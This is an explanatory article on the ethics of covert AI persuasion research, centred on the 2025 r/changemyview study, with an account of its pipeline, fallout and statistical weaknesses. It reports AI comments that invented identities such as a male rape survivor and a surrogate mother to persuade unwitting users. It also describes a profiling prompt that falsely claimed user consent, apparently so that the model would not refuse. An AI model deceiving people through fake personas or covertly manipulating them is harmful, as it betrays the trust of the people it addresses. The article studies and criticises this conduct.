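# The ethics of covert experiments on AI persuasion, including the 2025 Reddit study

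## Why researchers test AI persuasion on people, and what research ethics asks of them

Experiments on AI persuasion measure how much an AI system's words change what people believe or do. In most of them, the subjects are volunteers who know they are in a study, but in a covert experiment they do not know. The best-known covert experiment on AI persuasion, the Reddit study, ran from November 2024 to March 2025 on r/changemyview, a Reddit debating forum. Researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there without telling the forum's users. The users found out in April 2025, which revived an old argument in research ethics.

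The dispute over covert experiments comes from a conflict between two reasonable demands, realistic results and consent. People who know a researcher is watching may behave differently, so a study of volunteers can give a wrong picture of how persuasion works in ordinary life. But people who do not know they are in a study cannot consent to it, and consent is normally the first thing an ethics committee looks for.

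### Why anyone measures this

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. After further training, it can hold a conversation and argue for almost any position on request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. One person using one can produce thousands of replies in an afternoon and tailor each to facts known or guessed about its reader. Researchers call this tailoring personalisation.

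The usual concern, which the Zurich team raised in the abstract of *Can AI Change Your View?*, is that malicious actors could use persuasive AI to sway public opinion on a scale that human propagandists cannot reach. Other researchers hope that AI can correct false beliefs. In *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, Goel (2025) described an experiment in which people who held false political beliefs talked with ChatGPT for five rounds or five minutes, and 29% of them switched to a more accurate belief. But Goel also points out that a model that persuades through the quality of its messages could spread falsehoods in the same way.

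Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, distinguishes rational persuasion from harmful manipulation by method and result. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes rational persuasion as using facts to help people choose in their own interest, and harmful manipulation as exploiting emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. A change of mind looks the same on a rating scale in either case, so the laboratory measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics as well as whether it succeeds.

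Companies differ in how they include persuasion in their safety testing. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a danger threshold for harmful manipulation, still marked "exploratory", and the company bases its tests for that threshold on experiments with people. OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main rulebook for severe risks, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says it will be handled through usage rules and investigations of misuse. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* does list harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but the company prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. OpenAI wrote that document partly to satisfy the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers to assess harmful manipulation.

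Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, found it surprisingly hard to determine how persuasive AI now is. Linch cites laboratory experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which AI models were better than professional canvassers and expert debaters at changing minds in a single conversation, and nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising real money for a charity. However, the donations at stake were fractions of a pound, and Linch sees much less AI influence in the world at large than those results would suggest. Linch's best guess is that current systems are more persuasive than an average person but less persuasive than an average professional persuader. A realistic field experiment could help explain the gap between the laboratory results and AI's influence elsewhere.

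### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can persuade people to support banning cars from a town centre. She recruits 200 people and asks them to rate the idea from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). She randomly assigns half of them to the treatment, a ten-minute chat with a model that argues for the ban. The other half, the comparison group, chat with the same model about cooking. Then everyone rates the ban again.

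| Group | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment (model argues for the ban) | 40 | 52 | +12 |
| Comparison (model talks about cooking) | 41 | 44 | +3 |

The model's estimated effect is 9 points, which is the treatment group's 12-point change minus the 3-point change among people who heard no argument. The people who heard no argument may have moved because of a news story that week, or because being asked a second time softens people's views. The first rating is needed because the treatment group started a point lower, so comparing only the final averages would give 8 points.

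Random assignment is the most important part of the design. Had the volunteers picked their own chat, those already open to the ban might have chosen to discuss it, and no later analysis could fully separate their openness from the model's skill. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits nobody measured. The groups can still differ by chance, but the researcher can estimate how large such differences are likely to be. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference is √(20²/100 + 20²/100), or about 2.8, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3.5 to 14.5 points. The model probably did persuade people, but the effect could be small or large.

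Google DeepMind's studies follow the same plan on a larger scale. King reports nine of them, with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers measured each person's attitude, randomly assigned people to a comparison group without AI, a model explicitly instructed to manipulate, or a model without such instructions, and then measured attitudes again. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), the paper behind King's account, also includes choices with real stakes, because people can change their answers on a questionnaire without changing how they act.

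All of these people knew they were in a study. In the car-ban example, that knowledge would not change the calculation, but it could change the result. Volunteers read attentively because reading is their task, and they expect someone to ask for their opinion at the end. Some guess what the researcher hopes to find and respond accordingly, while others hold more firmly to their original views. The comparison group does not remove this problem, because awareness of the study may change how strongly the argument persuades people, and only the treatment group hears the argument.

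The risk is to a study's ecological validity, or realism, meaning how closely its conditions match those in which the behaviour normally occurs. *Can AI Change Your View?* criticises earlier research mainly for lacking it, because that research relied on paid participants who knew they were being observed. The abstract cites other work for the biases this may cause but reports no test of their size, so it leaves open whether awareness makes AI look more or less persuasive than it is. Studies can also be unrealistic in other ways. Goel notes that most existing studies leave out the incivility, partisan hostility and misinformation that ordinarily surround people's political beliefs.

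### What research ethics asks

Before a study on people begins, an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, reviews the plan. According to *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025), the committee checks that the researchers have minimized the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits. It also checks whether an ordinary person could understand the consent forms. It should monitor the study while it runs, including for departures from the approved plan. Such committees are much more routine in North America than elsewhere.

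Much of the vocabulary these committees use comes from the Belmont Report of 1979, which the US Department of Health and Human Services publishes in full as *Read the Belmont Report*. A national commission wrote it after Congress asked for the basic principles that should govern research on human subjects, and the commission settled on three.

Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot. This principle requires voluntary consent, a rule that goes back to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, the standard for judging physicians who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The Belmont Report describes withholding information that a person needs for a considered judgement as disrespectful, unless there are compelling reasons to do so.

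Beneficence is the duty to avoid harm and to achieve the best possible balance of benefit over harm. It comes from the Hippocratic maxim "do no harm", which the French physiologist Claude Bernard extended from treatment to research. Bernard held that one should not injure one person, whatever the benefit to others. The commission was less strict, holding that benefits to society can sometimes justify a risk to the subject, provided the researchers have protected the subject's rights.

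Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. The commission traced this concern to the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when poor patients on hospital wards served as research subjects and private patients got most of the improved care. It also cited the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which American researchers withheld effective treatment from rural Black men to avoid interrupting their observations. Under this principle, researchers should not choose people merely because they are easy to reach or manipulate. Users of an open internet forum are easy to reach, but the principle allows selection for reasons tied to the research question, and a forum devoted to changing minds is an obvious place to study how minds change.

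The report offers limited guidance here because, in a footnote, the commission declined to set any policy on "social experimentation". It thought such research might differ substantially from biomedical and behavioural research, and left the problem to a successor. An experiment on individual posters looks like the behavioural research the report covers, but one on a whole community is closer to social experimentation.

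Researchers put respect for persons into practice mainly through informed consent, which means that people voluntarily agree to take part after being told what matters about the study. The Belmont Report divides informed consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers normally tell participants about the procedure, its purpose, the risks and benefits, and their right to ask questions and to leave at any time.

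Deception means causing subjects to believe something false about the study, by a false statement or by deliberate concealment. Psychologists use it often, and the false belief can be limited to one detail. In Goel's experiment everyone talked to ChatGPT, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a human expert and others that it was a layperson, to find out whether the supposed source mattered. Participants changed their minds more when they believed they were talking to a human expert, but the ChatGPT label did not have this effect. The usual remedy is debriefing, in which the researchers tell subjects afterwards what they did, why, and what was false.

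A study can therefore deceive people who have consented to be in it. The researcher with the car-ban question could tell her volunteers that they will discuss local issues with a chatbot, and that she will explain one feature of the study only at the end. Unlike people in a covert experiment, they would know they were in a study and could refuse or leave halfway, even though they would not know that she was measuring persuasion. The Belmont Report accepts such incomplete disclosure on three conditions: the research needs it, it hides no risk that is more than minimal (roughly, greater than the risks of daily life), and the researchers have an adequate plan for debriefing. It adds that researchers must answer direct questions about the research truthfully, and must not withhold information merely because disclosing it would be inconvenient.

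For the covert version, she would have the model join the town's online discussion group under an invented name and argue for the ban. Nobody in the group could refuse to take part, and if a member asked the model whether it was a bot, a truthful answer would end the experiment. Covert experiments of this kind are older than the Reddit study. Sen and colleagues recall that in 2021 researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the volunteers who maintain Linux, a widely used operating system, to see whether their review would catch it. An ethics committee can sometimes waive the requirement for consent, under conditions set by law.

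### How r/changemyview works

Reddit consists of thousands of forums, called subreddits, which volunteer moderators run under their own rules as well as the site's. Kal Turnbull, a Scottish teenager, founded r/changemyview in January 2013, and by the time of the Reddit study it had almost four million users. A discussion begins when someone posts an opinion they hold but accept may be flawed, along with their reasons. The reasons must fill at least 500 characters, according to *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023). The poster then has three hours to start answering replies.

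Anyone may reply. A direct reply to the post must challenge at least one aspect of the view, while comments further down the thread may agree with the poster or take up a side issue. When a comment changes the poster's view, the poster replies with the Greek letter delta (Δ) and explains how and why it changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms the award and keeps a public leaderboard. Other readers can also give deltas, though *Winning Arguments* (2016), an early study of the forum's archive, counted only those from original posters.

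This is a remarkable supply of data for researchers who study persuasion. The post records an opinion beforehand, and the delta marks a change that the poster reports in their own words. But the delta is a rough measure. *Change My View?* (2026) notes that it can stand for a full reversal, a modified view, or a concession that the other side has a good point. It also misses any shift that the poster chooses not to acknowledge. *Can AI Change Your View?* gives a typical example, in which a poster wanted higher pay for teachers of subjects that are hard to staff. A commenter asked why pay shouldn't rise for all teachers. The poster called this a good argument, agreed that all teachers should earn enough to make the job competitive, and gave a delta. A person can agree to that and still think that physics teachers should earn more than English teachers.

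In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) state that the rules also prohibit undisclosed AI-generated content and bots, and they describe the forum as "a decidedly human space". The word "undisclosed" is relevant because the forum has its own bot, DeltaBot, which replies to users every day and which everyone there knows is a bot.

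## What was done on r/changemyview and how it came out

The Reddit study began as part of a larger proposal. In April 2024 a researcher at the University of Zurich asked the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences to review a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debates about values. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the project had four studies, one of which would place conversational AI agents in online forums, including subreddits. The other three involved no bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

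The committee singled out the forum study as "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* includes a later statement from a university spokesperson that such opinions are recommendations without legal force and that researchers are themselves responsible for carrying out their projects.

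The experiment departed from much of this advice. The team did not tell participants about the experiment while it ran, and its undisclosed AI comments broke the forum's rules. The team wrote in its extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, that the university's ethics committee had approved the study. The committee did review it, but its opinion included three reservations, which is much less than most readers would take "approved" to mean.

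The university says that the lead researcher left its employment in September 2024 and that the study started only after that. The first AI comments appeared in November. Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) confirms that nobody had told Reddit, the moderators or the users about the experiment.

### From a new post to an AI reply

The system had six steps, and the team's own example of an input is the teacher-pay post described earlier. In the first step, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, checked whether pre-2024 knowledge was enough to answer the post. The models that would write the replies had training data ending at different dates, the earliest in December 2023, so they could have written confident but wrong replies about later events. The system therefore skipped posts on subjects such as last week's election,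 while a post on teachers' pay would pass.

The second step assigned the post at random to one of three conditions:

- **Generic.** The models that wrote the reply received only the title and text of the post.
- **Personalisation.** They also received a short profile of the person who had written it.
- **Community aligned.** The reply came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the team had trained further on old comments that had earned a delta, so that its replies would match the forum's style and unwritten norms.

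The system stratified the assignment by grouping posts by topic and readability, then randomising within each group. Without this, one condition might by chance have received most of the posts about gun control, for example, and a difference between conditions could have reflected the subject rather than the method. There was no fourth condition in which the system left posts alone. For a human comparison, the team used the success rate of ordinary commenters on the forum.

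Only the personalisation condition used the third step, in which another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. 404 Media published the prompt, the team's written instructions to this model. It first assigns the model the role of "an expert investigator specializing in online profiling and text analysis". It then lists the options for each trait, such as six age bands for age, or progressive, conservative and centrist for political orientation, with "unknown" always available. It also lists the kinds of clue to look for, such as a mention of a first job for age, or a local sports team or regional phrase for location.

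In the fourth step, the system generated sixteen candidate replies. The generic and personalised ones came from a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, all released in 2024. In the fifth step, a model compared the drafts in pairs over four knockout rounds until one remained. Forum users saw only this winning draft, so the replies they read were not typical of those the system generated.

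In the sixth step, a semi-automated account posted the winning reply after a random delay of 10 minutes to three hours, drawn from a bell curve centred on 15 minutes. The abstract does not give a reason for the delay, but an essay-length answer that appeared seconds after a post would look machine-written.

The researchers wrote none of the comments, but they reported that one of them read every comment to make sure nothing harmful or unethical was posted.

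The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the moderators also complained that the researchers had moved to personalised arguments without seeking another ethics review. The researchers answered that they had used only broad demographic attributes and that a two-step process protected users' privacy. This fits the abstract, in which one model infers five traits from a user's posting history and the models that draft the reply receive only those traits. The Decoder found the answer hard to reconcile with the preregistration, the plan the team had filed before the experiment, because it included instructions to use personal information to make arguments more persuasive. The two accounts are compatible if "personal information" meant only the five traits, but that does not answer the moderators' complaint about the lack of another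 review.

### Invented lives, and a false statement about consent

Many of the comments were written in the first person, in the voice of someone who did not exist. This angered people most afterwards, and the abstract does not mention it.

In February 2025, in a discussion of sexual violence against men, one account posted a comment as a male survivor of statutory rape. The comment gave his age at the time as 15 and the woman's as 22, mentioned "several" other boys she had targeted, and described his feelings about it two decades later. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduced it at length. Another account wrote "as a Black man" and argued that algorithms and media corporations not owned by Black people had made the Black Lives Matter movement go viral. A third, according to The Decoder, claimed experience as a surrogate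 mother in opposing a ban on paid surrogacy. In each of these three cases, the invented life gave the speaker first-hand authority that an anonymous argument would have lacked. Other comments came from supposed doctors, lawyers, veterans, a trauma counsellor and a worker at a domestic violence shelter.

The Decoder suggests that the personas were part of the personalisation condition, but the abstract does not support this. Personalisation means tailoring a comment to its reader, and an invented speaker could have appeared in any of the three conditions. It is also unclear whether the researchers asked for personas or the models produced them unprompted. People on r/changemyview often argue from their own lives, so a model that imitates them will tend to invent personal experiences. Either way, the comments passed the researchers' own check.

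That check drew criticism on the day of disclosure. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, Willison quoted another persona and asked how it could have passed a review meant to keep out unethical content. According to a magazine article reposted by the AI Incident Database, the researchers maintained in a Reddit comment that none of the AI comments had advocated harmful positions. That is hard to believe of every comment, since The Decoder describes one account that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities and for executing drunk drivers who cause fatal accidents.

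In the prompt for profiling users, the researchers also told the model that the users in the study "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and that it should not worry about ethics or privacy. In fact, no user had consented to anything. Commercial models decline some requests to profile private individuals, so the false claim was probably meant to prevent a refusal.

### How many comments, posts and accounts

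Published figures for the size of the experiment range from 478 to 1,783, mostly because they count different things. The Decoder reported 1,783 comments, which earned 137 deltas. Synopsis, a University of Lausanne website, reported nearly 1,800 comments in more than 1,000 discussions. The number of discussions is consistent with the abstract, where the team reported commenting on 1,061 posts.

If the accounts left 1,783 comments under 1,061 posts, they averaged about 1.7 per post. The six steps produce one opening reply for each post, so most of the other 722 comments were probably replies to people who had answered the accounts. Some may also have been posted after the team wrote the abstract, since the experiment was then, in the team's words, "still ongoing".

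The team then discarded every post that had disappeared from the forum. This removed 583 of the 1,061 posts (55%), and the team calculated its published success rates from the remaining 478.

The delta counts differ in the same way. The highest success rate in the abstract is 18%, for personalised replies. At that rate, the 478 replies would have earned only 86 deltas, and the true number is nearer 70 if the three conditions were about the same size. The rest of the 137 deltas must have come from posts that later disappeared, from follow-up comments or from readers other than the original poster. Dividing 137 by 1,783 gives a success rate below 8%, but that rate is not comparable with the abstract's 18% because it counts every follow-up comment as a separate attempt to persuade.

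The released archive contains 1,532 comments, 251 fewer than The Decoder's count. Reddit removed material connected with the experiment, so some comments may already have been gone when the archive was compiled, but this is a guess.

The Washington Post reported in April 2025 that the team had opened 34 accounts and that Reddit soon hid 21 of them. That leaves 13, the number given in heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*.

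According to the abstract, users of the forum never raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. The team took this as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities unnoticed. However, 21 of the 34 accounts were hidden, and a Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed anything. Both statements can be true, because readers of a thread see a name and a text, while a platform's safety staff can look for signs of inauthentic accounts that no reader sees. Reddit appears to have caught many of the accounts without learning who was behind them, since its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said that the company had not known of the experiment. The users' experience is therefore better evidence of how convincing the comments were than of how well such a network would survive on the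 platform.

### March and April 2025

The researchers contacted the moderators after finishing data collection. They called this a disclosure step of the study. According to the article in the AI Incident Database, the two groups exchanged messages for more than a month before the moderators went public on 26 April, so the first contact must have come in March.

The researchers wrote in their note that they had not disclosed the use of AI because doing so "would have rendered the study unfeasible". They called the setting ethical because people on the forum ask for arguments against their own views. They apologised for breaking the rule against AI-generated comments, but said the subject was important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules". Heise online quotes a further apology, for "any disruption this may have caused", and an assurance that the likely findings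 substantially outweighed the risks.

The moderators were not satisfied and filed an ethics complaint with the university, asking for a public apology and for the university to block publication. They feared that a published paper would encourage others to run similar experiments on online communities. The university replied before the moderators told the public about the experiment, and they quoted the reply in their announcement. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, the faculty's ethics commission had investigated and formally warned the principal investigator. The commission had no power to stop publication and did not think that anyone should. The university said that the project yielded important insights and that its risks, including trauma, were minimal, so "suppressing publication is not proportionate to the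 importance of the insights". The Decoder adds that the commission recommended closer scrutiny of such studies and better coordination with online communities.

The moderators told the forum about the experiment early on Saturday 26 April. Their post called it unauthorised, and Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quoted their description of it as "psychological manipulation". They listed the accounts and described several of the personas, but withheld the researchers' names, as the researchers had asked. The post drew about 1,500 comments, many of them about trust. Within days, several academics publicly condemned the study and argued that it had harmed both users and the forum.

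A moderator who posts as DuhChappers told Retraction Watch that the moderators were glad to provide data and help to researchers, especially those who approached them first, and pointed to a list of studies in which the forum had taken part. The team behind this experiment had asked nobody, and it had manipulated members of the forum, whereas other researchers had only observed data. The moderators also contrasted the experiment with work by OpenAI, which had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test how persuasive its models were. DuhChappers argued that the personas broke Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation as well as the forum's own rule on AI.

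On the evening of Monday 28 April, Lee posted Reddit's response in the forum. Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said it had violated academic research norms, human rights norms, Reddit's user agreement and the forum's rules. The company had banned all the accounts and was preparing to send the university and the research team "formal legal demands", which Lee did not specify.

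By Tuesday, with the experiment now public, the university's position had changed markedly. Its spokesperson told 404 Media that the authorities would investigate the events in detail and critically examine how the committee had assessed the project. The committee intended to adopt a stricter review process and to coordinate with the communities on the platforms concerned before future experiments. The same faculty's commission had earlier defended publication, although the university already knew the same facts from the moderators' complaint.

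According to the university, the researchers decided of their own accord in the same few days not to publish the results. Until then they had defended the study and had declined, through an anonymous email address, to answer journalists' questions. By 30 April they had withdrawn public access to the abstract, though Retraction Watch had downloaded a copy.

In a later message to the forum, the researchers offered a "full and deeply felt apology" and said that they had permanently ended all use of the dataset. This went well beyond their first apology, in which they regretted breaking a rule but defended the decision to break it. They still said that they had carried out the study in good faith, and they regretted the discomfort it might have caused but did not say that they should have asked first.

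### Whose study it was

Most early reports, like the moderators' post, described the team as researchers from the University of Zurich, and the abstract's reference to the university's ethics committee implied the same. But the university later told Swissinfo that none of its researchers or students was engaged in the project while it ran, and that responsibility for the study and its publication therefore lay with the researchers alone.

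The university has an interest in this version, but it may still be true. An employer can easily check employment dates, and the statement is specific enough that an error would be embarrassing. The formal warning is a reason for doubt. Universities discipline their own staff, and it is hard to see what a warning would mean to someone who had left seven months earlier, unless some connection remained. The university also told 404 Media that it would not name "the department where the research took place", citing privacy. That phrase seems to imply that the research was done at the university, though the spokesperson may just have been careless with words.

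The researchers could settle the matter, but they have stayed anonymous, according to Swissinfo because they fear reprisals. The evidence supports at most that somebody conceived the project while employed at the university and submitted it to the university's committee, and that the team then ran it under the university's name, possibly without any current member taking part.

The sources also disagree on a smaller point, when the committee first heard of the study. The article in the AI Incident Database reports a university spokesperson as saying that the ethics board was notified only "last month", which would be around the time of the disclosure. Research Live and Swissinfo both give April 2024 and include details of the four-part project. The discrepancy most likely comes from someone confusing "last month" with "April of last year".

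Dominika Blonski, the data protection commissioner of the canton of Zurich, heads the only public authority known to have taken an interest in the study. She told Swissinfo in 2025 that she could not yet decide whom to investigate because she did not know whether the university or individual researchers had conducted it. She had not opened a formal investigation, but she was concerned that the study might have violated data protection law, especially by profiling users.

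### What has happened since

By late May 2025, Reddit was increasing its efforts to verify that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). The company told Research Live that it had refined its automated tools for detecting such accounts.

By December 2026, neither the university nor Reddit appears to have published any result of the internal inquiry or the legal demands. The data protection question also appears to have no public outcome. The contents list of the commissioner's report for 2025, on datenschutz.ch, includes a first inspection of an AI application but no entry that names Reddit or the study. Her office may still have looked into the study, since the list gives only headings. The inquiry and the legal demands may also have ended privately, with a settlement or a report that nobody outside the university has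 seen.

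## What the Reddit results show and where the design fails

Every known result of the Reddit study comes from the team's extended abstract, and the figures are interim because the experiment was still running when the team wrote it. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) predicted that nobody would ever fully assess the figures' accuracy. Still, the abstract has enough detail for readers to check much of it.

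The main finding is that AI comments earned deltas far more often than human ones. These are the figures in *Can AI Change Your View?*:

| Source of comment | Share earning a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99th | 98th |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98th | 96th |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88th | 75th |
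| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2–3% | – | – |

To calculate the percentiles, the team took everyone who had posted at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment and worked out how often each person's comments earned a delta. It classed as experts those who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The personalised system earned deltas at a higher rate than 98% of these experts.

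The team wrote that such ranks were "critically approaching thresholds that experts associate with the emergence of existential AI risks". The paper it cited grades AI systems by the share of skilled adults they outperform. But a chess program also passes the 99th percentile, and nobody takes that as a sign of danger to humanity. Kevin Munger, who has run online field experiments for nearly a decade, called the percentile claim "completely meaningless" in *do not worry about ethical implications*. That is too harsh, but the claim depends on which posts and human comments the team counted, and both choices are open to doubt.

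### Profiling users brought no detectable gain

The team assigned posts at random to the three AI conditions, so the comparisons among those conditions are the soundest in the study. The most interesting one, between personalised and generic comments, isolates the gain from profiling people, which was 1.2 percentage points.

The team published no test of that gap, so what follows is the author's own calculation. Assume that the 478 posts divided evenly, with about 159 in each condition. (The abstract does not give the split, but 159 reproduces all three published intervals for the AI conditions.) The standard error of the difference is then

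√(0.18 × 0.82/159 + 0.168 × 0.832/159) ≈ 0.043

and the 95% interval is 0.012 ± 0.083. Profiling might have cost the system 7 points or gained it more than 9. In raw numbers, the personalised comments earned about 29 deltas and the generic ones about 27.

The Decoder reported that personalised AI "showed the highest persuasive power", which is true of this sample but unsupported beyond it. The figures don't show that personalisation is useless either, because the study was too small to reliably detect a small difference. With 159 posts per condition, it had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of around 12 points. To detect a true gap of 1.2 points with the same reliability, the team would have needed almost 16,000 posts per condition. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* provides evidence more favourable to personalisation. In its debates, which participants had consented to,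 the model usually beat human opponents when it had personal data about them.

The community-aligned model was trained on comments that had earned deltas, yet it did about 8 points worse than the generic system, a gap just large enough that it is unlikely to be chance. However, the generic drafts came from three companies' models and the community-aligned drafts from only one. A tournament among more varied drafts may find a better winner, so the gap doesn't show that imitating successful commenters backfires. The CMV Mod Team complained that the mixture of models made it hard to know whether the findings were sound, and for this comparison the complaint is justified.

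### The posts that disappeared

All these rates exclude the 583 of the 1,061 posts that had since disappeared from the forum. Munger calls this a classic case of post-treatment bias, which arises when researchers choose which cases to count based on something that happened after the treatment.

Suppose the AI answers ten posts and persuades two of the posters. Four of the others lose interest and delete their posts. The real success rate is 20%, but a researcher who counts only the six remaining posts gets 33%.

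Something like this probably happened on r/changemyview. Under the forum's three-hour rule, posts could be removed if their authors never came back, and those authors awarded no deltas. Some people may also have deleted their posts because they were embarrassed to have lost the argument, which would create some bias in the other direction.

The plan the team filed in advance, which Munger quotes, contained another exclusion. A researcher would read each comment "before or shortly after its publication". If the comment was ethically problematic or mentioned that an AI had written it, the researcher would delete it and discard the post. A comment in which the model identified itself as an AI would therefore have been excluded from the results, though a real propagandist would have to count it as a failure. The abstract does not report how often this happened.

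How much could the missing posts matter? This is again the author's own calculation. The 478 surviving posts earned about 70 deltas between them, or 14.6%. In the worst case for the team, none of the 583 missing posts earned any. If the missing posts were spread evenly over the conditions, each published rate then shrinks to 45% of its value (478 divided by 1,061):

| Condition | Published rate | Rate if no missing post earned a delta |
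|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 8.1% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 7.6% |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 4.1% |
| All three together | 14.6% | 6.6% |

In the best case, all 137 deltas that The Decoder counted for the whole experiment came from these 1,061 posts, a rate of 12.9%. If that count is complete, the rate for all the posts is between 6.6% and 12.9%, so the published figures are too high.

Munger suggests that the missing posts could explain the whole effect. Against the published human rate, this is possible only for the community-aligned comments, which become hard to distinguish from the human baseline in the worst case. Personalised and generic comments would still have earned deltas about three times as often as human ones. The human rate may need the same correction, since it is unclear from the abstract whether the baseline also leaves out comments on posts that later disappeared.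 If it does, the human rate falls along with the AI rates, and the ratio between them may hold.

The percentiles would fall more. Unless the human rates also shrink, personalised comments with a true success rate of 8.1% would rank below the 88th percentile of regular users and the 75th percentile of experts, which is where the first table places the community-aligned system with a rate of 9.0%.

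The AI comments that the moderators released after the disclosure, with Reddit's permission, provide another check. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, counted 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, so the accounts hardly ever commented twice in the same discussion. If the same was true of all 1,783 comments in The Decoder's count, nearly every comment was a separate attempt at persuasion, and 137 deltas amount to a success rate of 7.7%, which is close to the worst case.

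But 1,515 threads are difficult to reconcile with the team's 1,061 posts. Reddit hid 21 accounts, all within their first two weeks according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025), and this may explain some of the difference. The archive covers 33 accounts, so it must include comments from most of the hidden ones, and the team may have left those comments out. If so, 7.7% is too low, because users couldn't give deltas to comments they couldn't see.

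### The comparison with human commenters

The finding that drew most attention was that AI did several times better than people, but it comes from a non-randomised comparison of the team's AI comments with whatever the forum's users happened to write. A randomised comparison is possible. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), for example, randomly assigned consenting volunteers to a human or an AI persuader.

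Without random assignment, the two sets of comments differ in many ways besides authorship. For example, each AI comment was the best of sixteen drafts. This is a reasonable way to test what a propagandist with such a system could achieve, because the propagandist could also generate sixteen drafts, but it is an unfair way to test whether AI argues better than people. A fair comparison would use the best of sixteen attempts by the same person, or at least a comment that a person had drafted and revised.

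The human baseline pools every direct reply to a post, including hastily written ones. Munger points out that very few people will take the time to write as much as a language model does. Half of the released AI comments were between 200 and 256 words long, and longer comments tend to do better on this forum regardless of who writes them. A system that beats the average reply may therefore have beaten mostly people who put in little effort.

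The expert percentiles are a better test, because people who have earned 30 deltas presumably know how to write a good reply. But even experts make passing remarks, and it is unclear from the abstract whether the individual rates count only direct replies to a post. If they include comments further down a thread, where people often talk to each other and have no view to change, the rates understate how persuasive the experts are.

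Some features of the comparison worked against the AI. People choose which posts to answer and can wait for a subject they know well, while the system had to answer whatever it was assigned. A human reply also counted as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the exchange that followed it.

The human baseline may also include comments written with AI. The Atlantic noted that the comparison assumes nobody else on the forum was using AI to sharpen their arguments. That was a large assumption by late 2024. *I understand your perspective* (2026), another study of the forum, avoided this problem by using only discussions from before 2016, which no large language model could have written. If AI helped some of the supposedly human commenters, the gap between AI and unaided people is larger than the published one.

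The team addressed some of these objections. Speed could also explain the results, because the system usually replied within minutes, while the poster was still reading and before others had made the same points. The team reports that the results held when it controlled for the time between post and comment. They were also consistent across topics and levels of readability, and the percentiles did not depend on the exact cut-offs for regular users and experts.

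The check on timing is valuable. The check on topics is much weaker than it sounds. Even with only five topics, 159 posts come to about 32 per topic, with perhaps five or six deltas each, so the check could detect only enormous differences. None of the checks accounts for effort, the sixteen drafts or the missing posts.

Even with a perfect human comparison, the study could not show that the AI comments changed any minds that would otherwise have stayed the same, because it had no control group of posts without AI comments. Posts on r/changemyview attract many replies, and the older discussions in *I understand your perspective* average 61 comments each. A poster who gave the AI a delta might have given one to somebody else later for the same argument. The team could have measured this by leaving a random third of the posts alone and comparing the share of posters in each group who gave a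 delta to anyone. That would also have exposed fewer people to the experiment.

### What a delta rewards

Unlike the car-ban experiment, the Reddit study did not collect ratings before and after the argument, so it had to use the delta in place of both.

A delta is a public gesture towards another user. According to the encyclopedia entry *r/changemyview*, people there consider it an honour, and the forum displays each user's deltas beside their name. Some posters give one because their view has changed, but others may want to thank a stranger for a careful reply, or to look open-minded to users who value that. Nobody asked the posters a week later what they thought. Deltas also miss changes of mind that posters keep to themselves and, as *Change My View?* warns, probably miss delayed ones too.

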